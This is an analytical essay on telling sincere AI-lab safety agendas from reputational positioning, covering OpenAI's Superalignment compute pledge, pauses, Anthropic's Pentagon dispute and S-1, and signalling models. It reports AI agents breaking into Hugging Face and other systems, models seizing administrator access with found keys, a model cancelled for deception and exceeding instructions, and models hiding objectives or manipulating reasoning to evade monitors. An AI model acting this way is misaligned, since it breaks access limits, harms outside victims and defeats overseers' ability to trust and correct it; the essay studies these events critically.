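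Competition also explains the gap in OpenAI's compute pledge less well than one might expect. The pledge covered only chips that the company had already secured, so it did not grow as competition intensified. Competition could still have made those chips more valuable for ChatGPT in the first year, when the Superalignment team was asking for them. Giving them up would have been a real sacrifice, but OpenAI could have foreseen it because it already ran a hugely popular chatbot when it made the pledge.

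### Changes of mind

Leaders who have sincerely changed their minds should be able to say when and on what evidence, preferably before they change their conduct. Some of their new opinions should also be inconvenient for them.

Amodei's call for a slowdown meets these tests fairly well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He became convinced that the industry now has to slow down after AI began to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks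 spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

The timing is slightly awkward because OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, and Anthropic was still saying in mid-August that it had no need to pause. METR published its investigation of the incident later in August, so Amodei may have learned more after that statement.

Others noticed that the change of mind was convenient. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. The company in front probably loses least if everyone slows down. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, nevertheless responded favourably. They would be less likely to do so if they thought the proposal would lock in Anthropic's lead,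 though praising an essay doesn't commit them to anything.

A change of mind is a weaker explanation for what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, because Altman and Brockman described theirs only after the team was gone. OpenAI handled its Preparedness Framework better, announcing in advance that it was rewriting the document. Axios notes that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical.

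### Safety work outside safety teams

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it said it had moved the researchers into its general research department. If they continued their work there, safety research should use compute in ordinary training runs and improve how ordinary models behave.

Aaron Holmes of The Information reported at the time that several safety experts thought this might be an improvement. They thought keeping the team separate may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set safety researchers against their colleagues. Holmes also gave reasons for doubt. The new structure appeared to give Altman more direct power, and the new committee that was to advise the eight-person board on safety consisted of Altman and three other board members.

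Some of the predicted evidence has since appeared. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the better behaviour of GPT-6 Astra to several long-running lines of alignment work, from changes in pretraining to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested the model's behaviour on hacking tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the trials, and Astra never did. The difference is large enough to be hard to dismiss, even though OpenAI designed the test and trained both models.

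OpenAI's monitoring also uses a lot of compute. When one of its more capable models trains with tools, other programs inspect its internal activity, reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20 per cent as much compute as running the monitored model. The 2023 pledge was also for 20 per cent, but of the compute OpenAI had secured by then. If the monitored activity used 10 per cent of the company's chips, monitoring would use another 2 per cent. That would match the largest share the Superalignment team reportedly received, and it might not appear in any safety team's budget.

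However, the monitoring protects OpenAI from its current models, whereas the 2023 agenda was about controlling systems much smarter than people. Moving researchers to other departments also can't explain why the team was short of chips before the move.

### Disagreement inside a company

A company whose leaders and researchers disagree may publish an agenda that one group believes in and another won't fund. In that case, its conduct should depend on who is in charge and change when people leave.

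OpenAI lost some of the people most worried about safety when Anthropic's founders left. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, though some said personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also mattered. Later, the Superalignment team's shortage of chips got worse after Sutskever stopped coming to work.

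Disagreement between factions is a less complete explanation for the two essays OpenAI published on the same Sunday in September 2026. In one, the company described how fast AI was accelerating its research and reported that its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day running AI agents. In the other, Pachocki warned that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds the same conflict within Pachocki's essay, which argues both for quickly training much smarter models, to build defences, and for slowing down.

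Internal disagreement makes it harder to say why a company published an agenda. Leike and Sutskever, who led the 2023 effort, were evidently sincere, whatever the executives who controlled the chips intended. But those executives let OpenAI announce a specific figure for computing power in its own name. If the people responsible for products win every dispute about resources, the result is the same as decoupling, and the chief executive is responsible for letting it continue.

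### Over-optimism

A company that was merely too optimistic would have supplied the promised people and chips and then missed its target. OpenAI will probably miss the July 2027 deadline in its 2023 agenda, which relied on an automated alignment researcher. According to Kahn, the company said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is eight months after OpenAI had hoped to finish the work, much of which the automated researcher was supposed to do.

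OpenAI also admitted that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Pachocki added that reading a model's written reasoning, one of the main ways to check it, is becoming less reliable. The newest models can manipulate that text, and they sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any.

Over-optimism is a good explanation for a missed deadline, particularly since nobody knew how long aligning superintelligence would take and OpenAI said in 2023 that success was not guaranteed. It does not explain the missing compute, because OpenAI knew how many chips it had.

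Of these explanations, competition for chips and disagreement among leaders fit the Superalignment shortfall best. Neither rules out positioning, because executives who always intended to put products first could have approved the announcement to attract goodwill and job applications. Competition and a real change of mind better explain Anthropic's abandoned pause, since the company disclosed the change and gave its reasons.

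### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders explain their concessions to competition, and they also argue that a company that cares about safety has to stay near the front. In 2023 the company's reason was that researchers need access to large models to study the worst problems, but Amodei now puts more weight on influence.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the premise that the danger of AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Several companies and countries can build AI, so one company could not prevent it by abstaining. But a careful company can change how the others behave. They can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, they may copy its practices to compete for staff, and its published risk analyses help the public supervise the industry. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and stresses that he does not mean rushing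 to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

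Amodei concedes that the strategy has a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence on the others but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He thinks a company further back could still have some influence. He considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

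Nobody has measured how much risk a careful developer removes or adds, but an invented example shows what has to be true for the strategy to work. Suppose the developer's own precautions reduce total risk by 5 units, and it persuades four rivals to take precautions worth 2 units each. Together these remove 13 units of risk, so the world is safer with the developer only if its presence adds less than 13 units by speeding up the race.

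Pachocki, by contrast, thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems" against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, because the danger of powerful AI becomes a reason to build more of it. If someone else would build the dangerous system anyway, defenders would need something comparable, so the argument isn't quite circular. But it gets weaker as the defender moves ahead of everyone else, because the defender is then creating the capabilities that others will have to defend against.

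### Whether the argument can excuse anything

The blog essay *Two Anthropics* objects that the faster Anthropic scales, the more its case for safety rests on rivals copying its practices rather than on its own restraint. Rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once it competes seriously with them for revenue and contracts. The essay also questions whether the similarity between the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is evidence of Anthropic's influence, since the three companies faced similar regulatory pressure and may have arrived at similar policies independently.

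A broader objection is that the argument can justify any concession, so that no conduct would count against the company. Influence requires money, chips, customers and access to politicians, so a company can describe whatever it does to get them as a contribution to safety. It can say that it would lose its influence if it didn't release a model early to win customers, or weaken a policy to avoid falling behind.

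Anthropic's history shows how far the argument can be extended. According to "Core Views", the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2024, it was advertising Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors on most of the common benchmarks, and in September 2026 Karpf described the company as winning. The 2023 argument required only access to large models, not to the best ones. Each step may have seemed reasonable after the previous one, but the argument set no limit. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. If they are right, Anthropic is dangerous because of the lead that is supposed to make it useful.

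Defenders of the strategy can answer this by saying in advance what the company would refuse to do. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but this is a weak answer because Anthropic's own leaders would decide when that condition had been met. His commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee is more useful because it lets them check whether the company keeps to its limits. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Cases where safety conflicted with commercial success are also helpful evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, but he gives no amounts.

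### OpenAI's paused training run

In August 2026 OpenAI held back training runs, a bigger sacrifice than a company would make if it wanted only a reputation for safety. OpenAI confirmed on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. According to OpenAI, it restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

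OpenAI says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. While rebuilding them, it moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. It had also delayed the release of Astra because the model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. This may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyberattack capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

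Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered only some aspects of training and that smaller runs continued under stricter controls, so it was narrower than some headlines implied.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, so another escape could have brought lawsuits as well as embarrassment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Almost any company would stop work to fix a security flaw like that, whatever it thought about superintelligence. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares and was losing senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that he thought OpenAI's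 effort was legitimate, but that even more researchers would have left without a pause.

A chip shortage might be another reason, because postponing a large run frees capacity for customers. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But that happened in September, after the large run had restarted, so the shortage fits Altman's talk of slowing down that month better than it fits the August pause.

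These motives explain nearly all of the two-week pause. They explain less of the longer delay to the largest run, which OpenAI kept on hold while it looked for evidence that its models were aligned. Helen Toner, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman in 2023 and had little reason to flatter him, called the pause a positive sign. But OpenAI restarted the large run only ten days after the announcement and released Astra within about a week of the restart. The episode shows that OpenAI will accept a delay of several weeks after a serious accident, but it leaves open whether the company would accept a delay of several months if there had been no accident.

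### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had already paid to develop the model, and people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra.

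The obvious self-interested explanation for OpenAI cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is that the product was faulty. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model's biggest improvement was supposed to be in doing tasks without human help. A business that leaves an agent to work alone needs to know that it will stay within its instructions and report honestly on what it did, so the model failed at what OpenAI most wanted to sell. An accident involving it could also have led to lawsuits, only two months after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also had another new model to sell in the meantime, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra as the cancelled model's successor in November.

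This probably explains most of the decision not to sell the model. OpenAI's openness about its reasons is almost as easy to explain, because *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported the cancellation and the company had to respond. Even so, a company that cared only about appearances could have trained the model to do better on a few tests and released it on time. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a launch, or at least that its leaders listen to their objections. It reveals little about the research agenda, because a company can reject a deceptive model without funding any work on aligning superintelligence.

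### Anthropic's delay and its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models on 30 November and also postponed pretraining its next one from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

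Anthropic's delay did not follow an accident, so it is harder to explain as damage control than OpenAI's pause in August. A late model could also reduce the value of the many shares that Anthropic's founders and staff still owned, although cynics can point out that the delay came eleven days after the company's shares began trading, when it already had its investors' money. The delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks if the security work would have held up the model anyway.

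Anthropic took a larger risk in its dispute with the Pentagon. It had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply AI for national security, and the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, as it had threatened to do. The label put the contract at risk and could also drive away other companies that work for the military. The refusal also created an opening for OpenAI, which quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

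Anthropic's public refusal to help with surveillance was good publicity among customers and engineers who distrust the government, and giving in might have driven away some of its staff. The contract was also small compared with the company's total revenue. All this made the refusal less of a sacrifice, but the benefits for publicity and staff retention were uncertain, while the Pentagon had announced the penalty in advance. If Anthropic had cared only about positioning, it would more likely have compromised quietly on the wording.

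The dispute also partly answers the objection that the frontier argument excuses everything. Anthropic could have reasoned that it had to accept the Pentagon's terms to keep its influence over how the military uses AI, but it did not. This is evidence that Anthropic will hold to some limits on how customers use its models. Its research agenda has not been tested in this way, because no government has threatened to punish the company for studying interpretability.

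### Publishing unfavourable findings

Companies also accept a disadvantage when they publish evidence against themselves, because competitors, plaintiffs and regulators can use it. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that the company had missed warning signs weeks earlier and that its own training might have contributed to the agents' behaviour. Axios reports that the investigation also described a second internal model that found security keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to give itself administrator access.

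OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, since the attack had outside victims and METR was investigating. Publishing its own account let OpenAI explain the failure in its own words. This explains why it published a report better than it explains the report's detail, because the public might never have heard of the second model if the report had left it out. Some unfavourable findings also make good advertising. OpenAI published Sol's 56 per cent failure rate shortly before launching a replacement with a failure rate of zero.

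OpenAI was less open about another incident. According to Kahn, evidence emerged in early September that a different swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. As far as the public knew, no outside investigator had been looking into that incident, so the company had less reason to expect anyone to find out.

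## Which evidence separates a sincere agenda from positioning

A sincere company and one that is only positioning itself may publish the same safety agenda, so outsiders need evidence that one would be more likely to produce than the other. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with examples about jobs and advice, and two of their models apply fairly directly to safety agendas.

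### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make, that binds nobody and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. The action affects both of them, and the receiver understands the sender's motives. The paper shows that if their interests differ, the sender in equilibrium divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in.

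Suppose a developer's devotion to safety lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to give the developer exactly as much freedom as its devotion deserves, but the developer always wants 0.1 more. If the regulator believed exact figures, every developer would exaggerate, so the regulator could not rely on the figures. At most two messages can carry information, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The regulator responds to each with the average of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so developers below 0.3 prefer to send the lower message, those above it prefer the higher one, and none gains by lying.

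Seventy per cent of developers send the flattering message, so it reveals little about any of them. If the developer wanted at least 0.25 more freedom than it deserved, no message would carry any information. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but confirmed the theorem.

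A published safety agenda may be more informative to a job applicant than to a regulator. A company that needs interpretability researchers gains little by attracting people who would rather do other work, but it may gain a great deal if a regulator overestimates its caution.

### Costly signals

Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* explained how an action can inform people when talk does not. In his main example, some workers produce 2 units and others 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. The less productive workers need twice as much effort to get the same education. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else, so education raises the wage by 1. If reaching that level takes effort equivalent to 1.5 in wages for the less productive workers and 0.75 for the more productive, only the more productive will study. Education teaches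 nothing useful in this model and informs employers only because the effort it takes differs between the two groups.

For a safety agenda, let B be the benefit a company gets from appearing sincere. An act separates the two kinds of company if

cost to a sincere company < B < cost to a positioning company

Suppose a company would lose $100 million of product revenue by giving safety researchers the chips it promised them. A sincere company that values the research itself at $70 million loses a net $30 million, while a company that is only positioning itself values the research at nothing and loses the full $100 million. If a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to either company, only the sincere one will hand over the chips.

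Expense alone does not distinguish a sincere company from one that is positioning itself. A $40 million advertising campaign about safety costs both companies the same, so both would buy it. The value of a good name also changes over time. If a share sale or a pending law raised it to $150 million, both companies would deliver the chips, and outsiders would learn nothing about their motives. The same act may therefore be much less informative just before a company goes public than in a quiet year.

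### How far evidence moves the odds

Few acts separate the two kinds of company perfectly, so it helps to measure how strongly each piece of evidence favours one over the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the company is sincere, divided by its probability if the company is positioning. The rule for updating is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The percentages below are invented, since nobody has measured them. The last column starts from a 50 per cent chance that the company is sincere.

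| Evidence | Sincere companies | Positioning companies | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a pledge | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Makes no pledge | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Delivers the pledged resources | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| Does not deliver them | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 30% |

A pledge barely changes the odds that a company is sincere, because almost every company makes one. In this example, delivering on the pledge multiplies those odds by twelve. Failing to deliver lowers them by much less, because 40 per cent of sincere companies also fail, perhaps because competition became fiercer or the pledge's main supporter left.

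People who start with different opinions of a company's sincerity will still disagree after seeing it deliver on its safety agenda, even if they agree on how strong that evidence is. A critic who gave the company a 20 per cent chance of being sincere would raise it to 75 per cent, and a supporter who started at 80 per cent would reach 98.

The ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if each piece would be equally likely whether or not the others had appeared. Suppose that 70 per cent of sincere companies and 10 per cent of positioning companies publish good papers on the promised topics, a ratio of 7. Multiplying this by the ratio of 12 for delivery gives 84, which is too high because researchers who receive chips usually publish something, whatever their employer's motives. Among companies that delivered, perhaps 90 per cent of the sincere ones and 75 per cent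 of the positioning ones publish good papers, a ratio of only 1.2. The correct total is 12 × 1.2, or 14.4. Starting from even odds, this puts the chance that the company is positioning at about 6.5 per cent, whereas a ratio of 84 would put it at 1.2 per cent.

Critics can also make the mistake of counting the same evidence more than once. Kahn's sources and the *New Yorker*'s together make it more certain that the Superalignment team was short of chips, but both describe the same shortage. Leike resigned over that shortage, so his resignation is only partly new evidence.

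### Five tests

A good test looks for conduct that is likely from a sincere company and unlikely from a positioning one. The two models suggest five:

1. Was the promise specific enough to fail?
2. Did it alter a decision at a commercial cost?
3. Did resources follow?
4. Does the company tell every audience the same thing?
5. Does it announce its own retreats?

If no conduct would break a promise, sincere companies and those that are only positioning will both keep it, so keeping it is not evidence either way. This is the objection to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where much depends on whether the company can make a strong case that its models are safe enough. "They decide what is a good argument", Mowshowitz writes, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it. Karnofsky thinks the new version preserves the goals of the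 old policy.

The conditions that trigger the policy's requirements are more specific than the required response, and one of them may soon apply. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic filed an amended share prospectus on 2 November telling investors it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would bring extra safety rules into force. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the definition. But after this warning it would have trouble explaining a long silence on the subject, so outsiders could now at least partly tell if it broke its promise.

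A decision passes the commercial cost test only if the company would have decided differently without its safety agenda. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra passes only weakly, because a company with no interest in safety might also have cancelled a product that was so hard to sell. If 80 per cent of sincere companies and 50 per cent of those engaged in positioning would have cancelled it, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises the probability of sincerity from 50 to 62 per cent.

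Refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic more. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the supply chain designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, regardless of how the case ends. A company concerned only with positioning would have had good reason to avoid all this, so the refusal passes the test much more clearly, though it did not concern the research agenda.

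OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute is the obvious example of a resource commitment. The table treats delivery as all or nothing, which is too crude for a team that received some chips. Suppose that, of the 40 per cent of sincere companies that fall short, three-quarters still deliver at least half of what they promised. Then 30 per cent of all sincere companies nearly deliver and 10 per cent fall far short. Suppose the figures for positioning companies are 15 and 80 per cent. Falling far short then has a likelihood ratio of 10/80, or 0.125, and lowers the chance of sincerity from 50 to 11 per cent. Nearly delivering has a ratio of 30/15, or 2, so it is evidence of sincerity.

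Which of these applies to OpenAI depends on how one reads its pledge. The team's compute fell far short if the pledge meant 20 per cent, but may have only narrowly missed if it meant 5 per cent. The 20 per cent reading is closer to what most people understood in 2023, and on that reading the pledge fails this test badly.

### What Anthropic tells investors and everyone else

A company that believes its own warnings should give them to every audience, though not necessarily in the same words. One that warns for effect should sound more alarmed to audiences that reward alarm than to those that penalize it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes "doom marketing" as hyping products as so good that they're bad. Critics who accuse Anthropic of this would expect its warnings to vary by audience in that way. The company's S-1 can be used to compare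 what it tells investors with what it tells the public.

People at Anthropic have spoken bluntly in public about the dangers of AI. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Hubinger as saying in September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He added that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that build their successors. Marks, speaking for himself, named commercial pressure as one reason companies continue despite the risks. The same month, Amodei told a television audience, "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

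The S-1 contains a more cautious sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. In it, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. Anthropic does not state there whether it shares these concerns or how probable it considers the risks. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

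Some of the difference arises because a prospectus conventionally describes risks to the business. Anthropic's therefore presents inadequate safety measures as a possible cause of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), which is an odd tone for the subject of human extinction. A lawyer would also hesitate to print an executive's guess of 10 to 25 per cent, which no one could defend with data if a shareholder sued. Amodei has a further reason to leave it out, because in his November essay he rejects the idea of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

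The widely reported length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of sincerity. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not accused of threatening humanity, has 50,400. Companies with unfamiliar technology probably list many risks because their lawyers cannot tell which will matter.

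Legal liability makes a prospectus somewhat more informative than an interview. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A prospectus is closer to verifiable disclosure because investors can sue over false statements. If Anthropic's warnings were only a sales technique, one might expect its lawyers to remove them, but they did not. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) found the same phrase in plans for the prospectus a month before the company published it. However, shareholders rarely sue because a company warned them too much, and after Hubinger's public remarks, leaving out its staff's concerns would have been riskier for the company than including them.

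The specific admissions are better evidence. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and looked at somebody's personal information. The company also wrote that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Its researchers describe much the same dangers in public, but most interviews give less detail than these admissions.

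The S-1 and Amodei's September essay differ more on AI that improves itself. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the S-1 is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In the essay, Amodei gave this process as a main reason to slow down. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down together and expects to be punished for doing so alone, and Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that a slowdown has to involve the whole industry. But Anthropic delayed its next model on its own a month later, so in that case it acted more cautiously than its message to investors suggested.

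What companies tell lawmakers is harder to study because much of it is private. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists loss of control beside biological and cyber risks and adds that automated AI research could amplify all three. Its wording is mild, warning that AI systems acting outside their developers' control could become "much harder to control". In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin, a critic of the company, alleges that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, talks about alignment in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists when he discusses existential risk with officials. Outsiders cannot check this without records of those meetings. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Clark also helped write the company's public call in June for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, which officials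 could read.

Anthropic describes the danger of AI in milder language to investors and policymakers than its researchers use in public, but it does not deny the danger to any of these audiences. Nearly every company that let lawyers edit its prospectus would show this pattern. If 85 per cent of sincere companies and 95 per cent of positioning ones would show it, the likelihood ratio is about 0.9, and the odds that Anthropic is sincere hardly change. A flat contradiction, such as telling officials in private that extinction is science fiction, would be much stronger evidence against sincerity.

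### Retreats

A company that publishes an agenda to gain goodwill has a reason to abandon it quietly, since an announcement would reduce that goodwill. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving up its pledge to pause and accepted the bad publicity. The announcement is only weak evidence of sincerity, because so many people were watching the policy that a silent change would have come out within days.

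Small retreats are more informative about a company's candour because they interest few people outside the field, so the company can expect to get away with hiding them. Zhu counted 27 silent changes in the same revision. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, relays a similar accusation that, over several revisions, Anthropic removed promises to plan for pauses, to define the next safety level before training models at the current one, and to keep strong protections against insider threats, all without openly acknowledging it.

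In a passage about Anthropic's long safety reports, Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball, who grades companies' documentation every week, concludes that a report's length does not measure its completeness.

### How companies could learn to pass

Any test that outsiders rely on gives positioning companies a reason to pass it. Suppose that 60 per cent of sincere companies appear to deliver the resources they pledged, compared with 5 per cent of positioning companies. If positioning companies then learn to count ordinary product testing as safety research, and 30 per cent of them appear to deliver, sincere companies go from being 12 times as likely to pass the test to only twice as likely, even though their own behaviour hasn't changed.

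A company can pass each of these tests without being sincere. It can make a specific promise about work it has nearly finished, then announce that it met the target early. To show a commercial sacrifice, it can cancel a weak product and say it did so for safety reasons. It can make its statements consistent by having lawyers approve all of them, which would silence people like Hubinger and leave outsiders knowing less. It can also avoid having to announce a retreat by promising almost nothing.

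Outsiders can make some positioning harder to pass off as sincere. They can ask when work on a goal began, decide before an announcement what would count as safety research, or look at decisions the company did not expect anyone to examine. But demanding ever larger sacrifices is not a good test. In Spence's example of education as a signal to employers, any level that costs the less productive workers between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, so a level near 2 wastes more effort than one near 1 and gives employers no extra information. A developer that gave up $1 billion in sales to prove its sincerity might have done more good by making those sales and spending $100 million of the revenue on research.

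The most robust tests are those a company can pass only by doing what it promised. One such test is whether the company actually delivers chips to researchers who are free to use them, because even a cynical company that passes has paid for the research.

### Sincere and still inadequate

None of these tests measures whether an agenda would work. Suppose an agenda has a 20 per cent chance of making advanced AI safe if the company is sincere, and a 5 per cent chance if it is positioning. If the two are equally likely, the overall chance of success is 12.5 per cent. Proof that the company delivered its resources raises the chance that it is sincere to 92 per cent, but raises the chance of success only to about 19 per cent, because almost all the remaining doubt is about the science.

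Hubinger's view that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for superintelligence reflects the same distinction. The company told investors something similar, warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to Nolan, it also disclosed that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine the work. A company could therefore fund every project on its agenda and describe it honestly, but still get results it should not trust.

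## What auditors, regulators and investors can check

Companies hold the records that would best distinguish a sincere agenda from positioning, such as logs of which projects ran on which chips. Outsiders can grade what a company publishes, send evaluators inside, or rely on laws against false statements. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges such arrangements by public administration scholar Mark Bovens's standard that overseers must be able to observe conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Rost finds all three powers in American regulation of medical devices, where manufacturers submit evidence before selling a device, expert committees discuss it, and the regulator can order a recall. Nobody yet has all three over a frontier developer's research agenda.

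### Grading what companies publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 safety frameworks in December 2025. It scored each framework from 0 (no mention) to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

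Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, while the median was 18. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and none reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would accept. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall, more than any actual company, because different companies did best on different criteria.

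These scores depend heavily on wording. Google DeepMind finished just below Meta because it relied more on discretionary phrases, although other graders put Google DeepMind ahead. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The graders' organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a wider range of evidence. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, its staff gathered material on nine companies up to 3 June, including research papers, test results, news reports and five companies' answers to a 35-question survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

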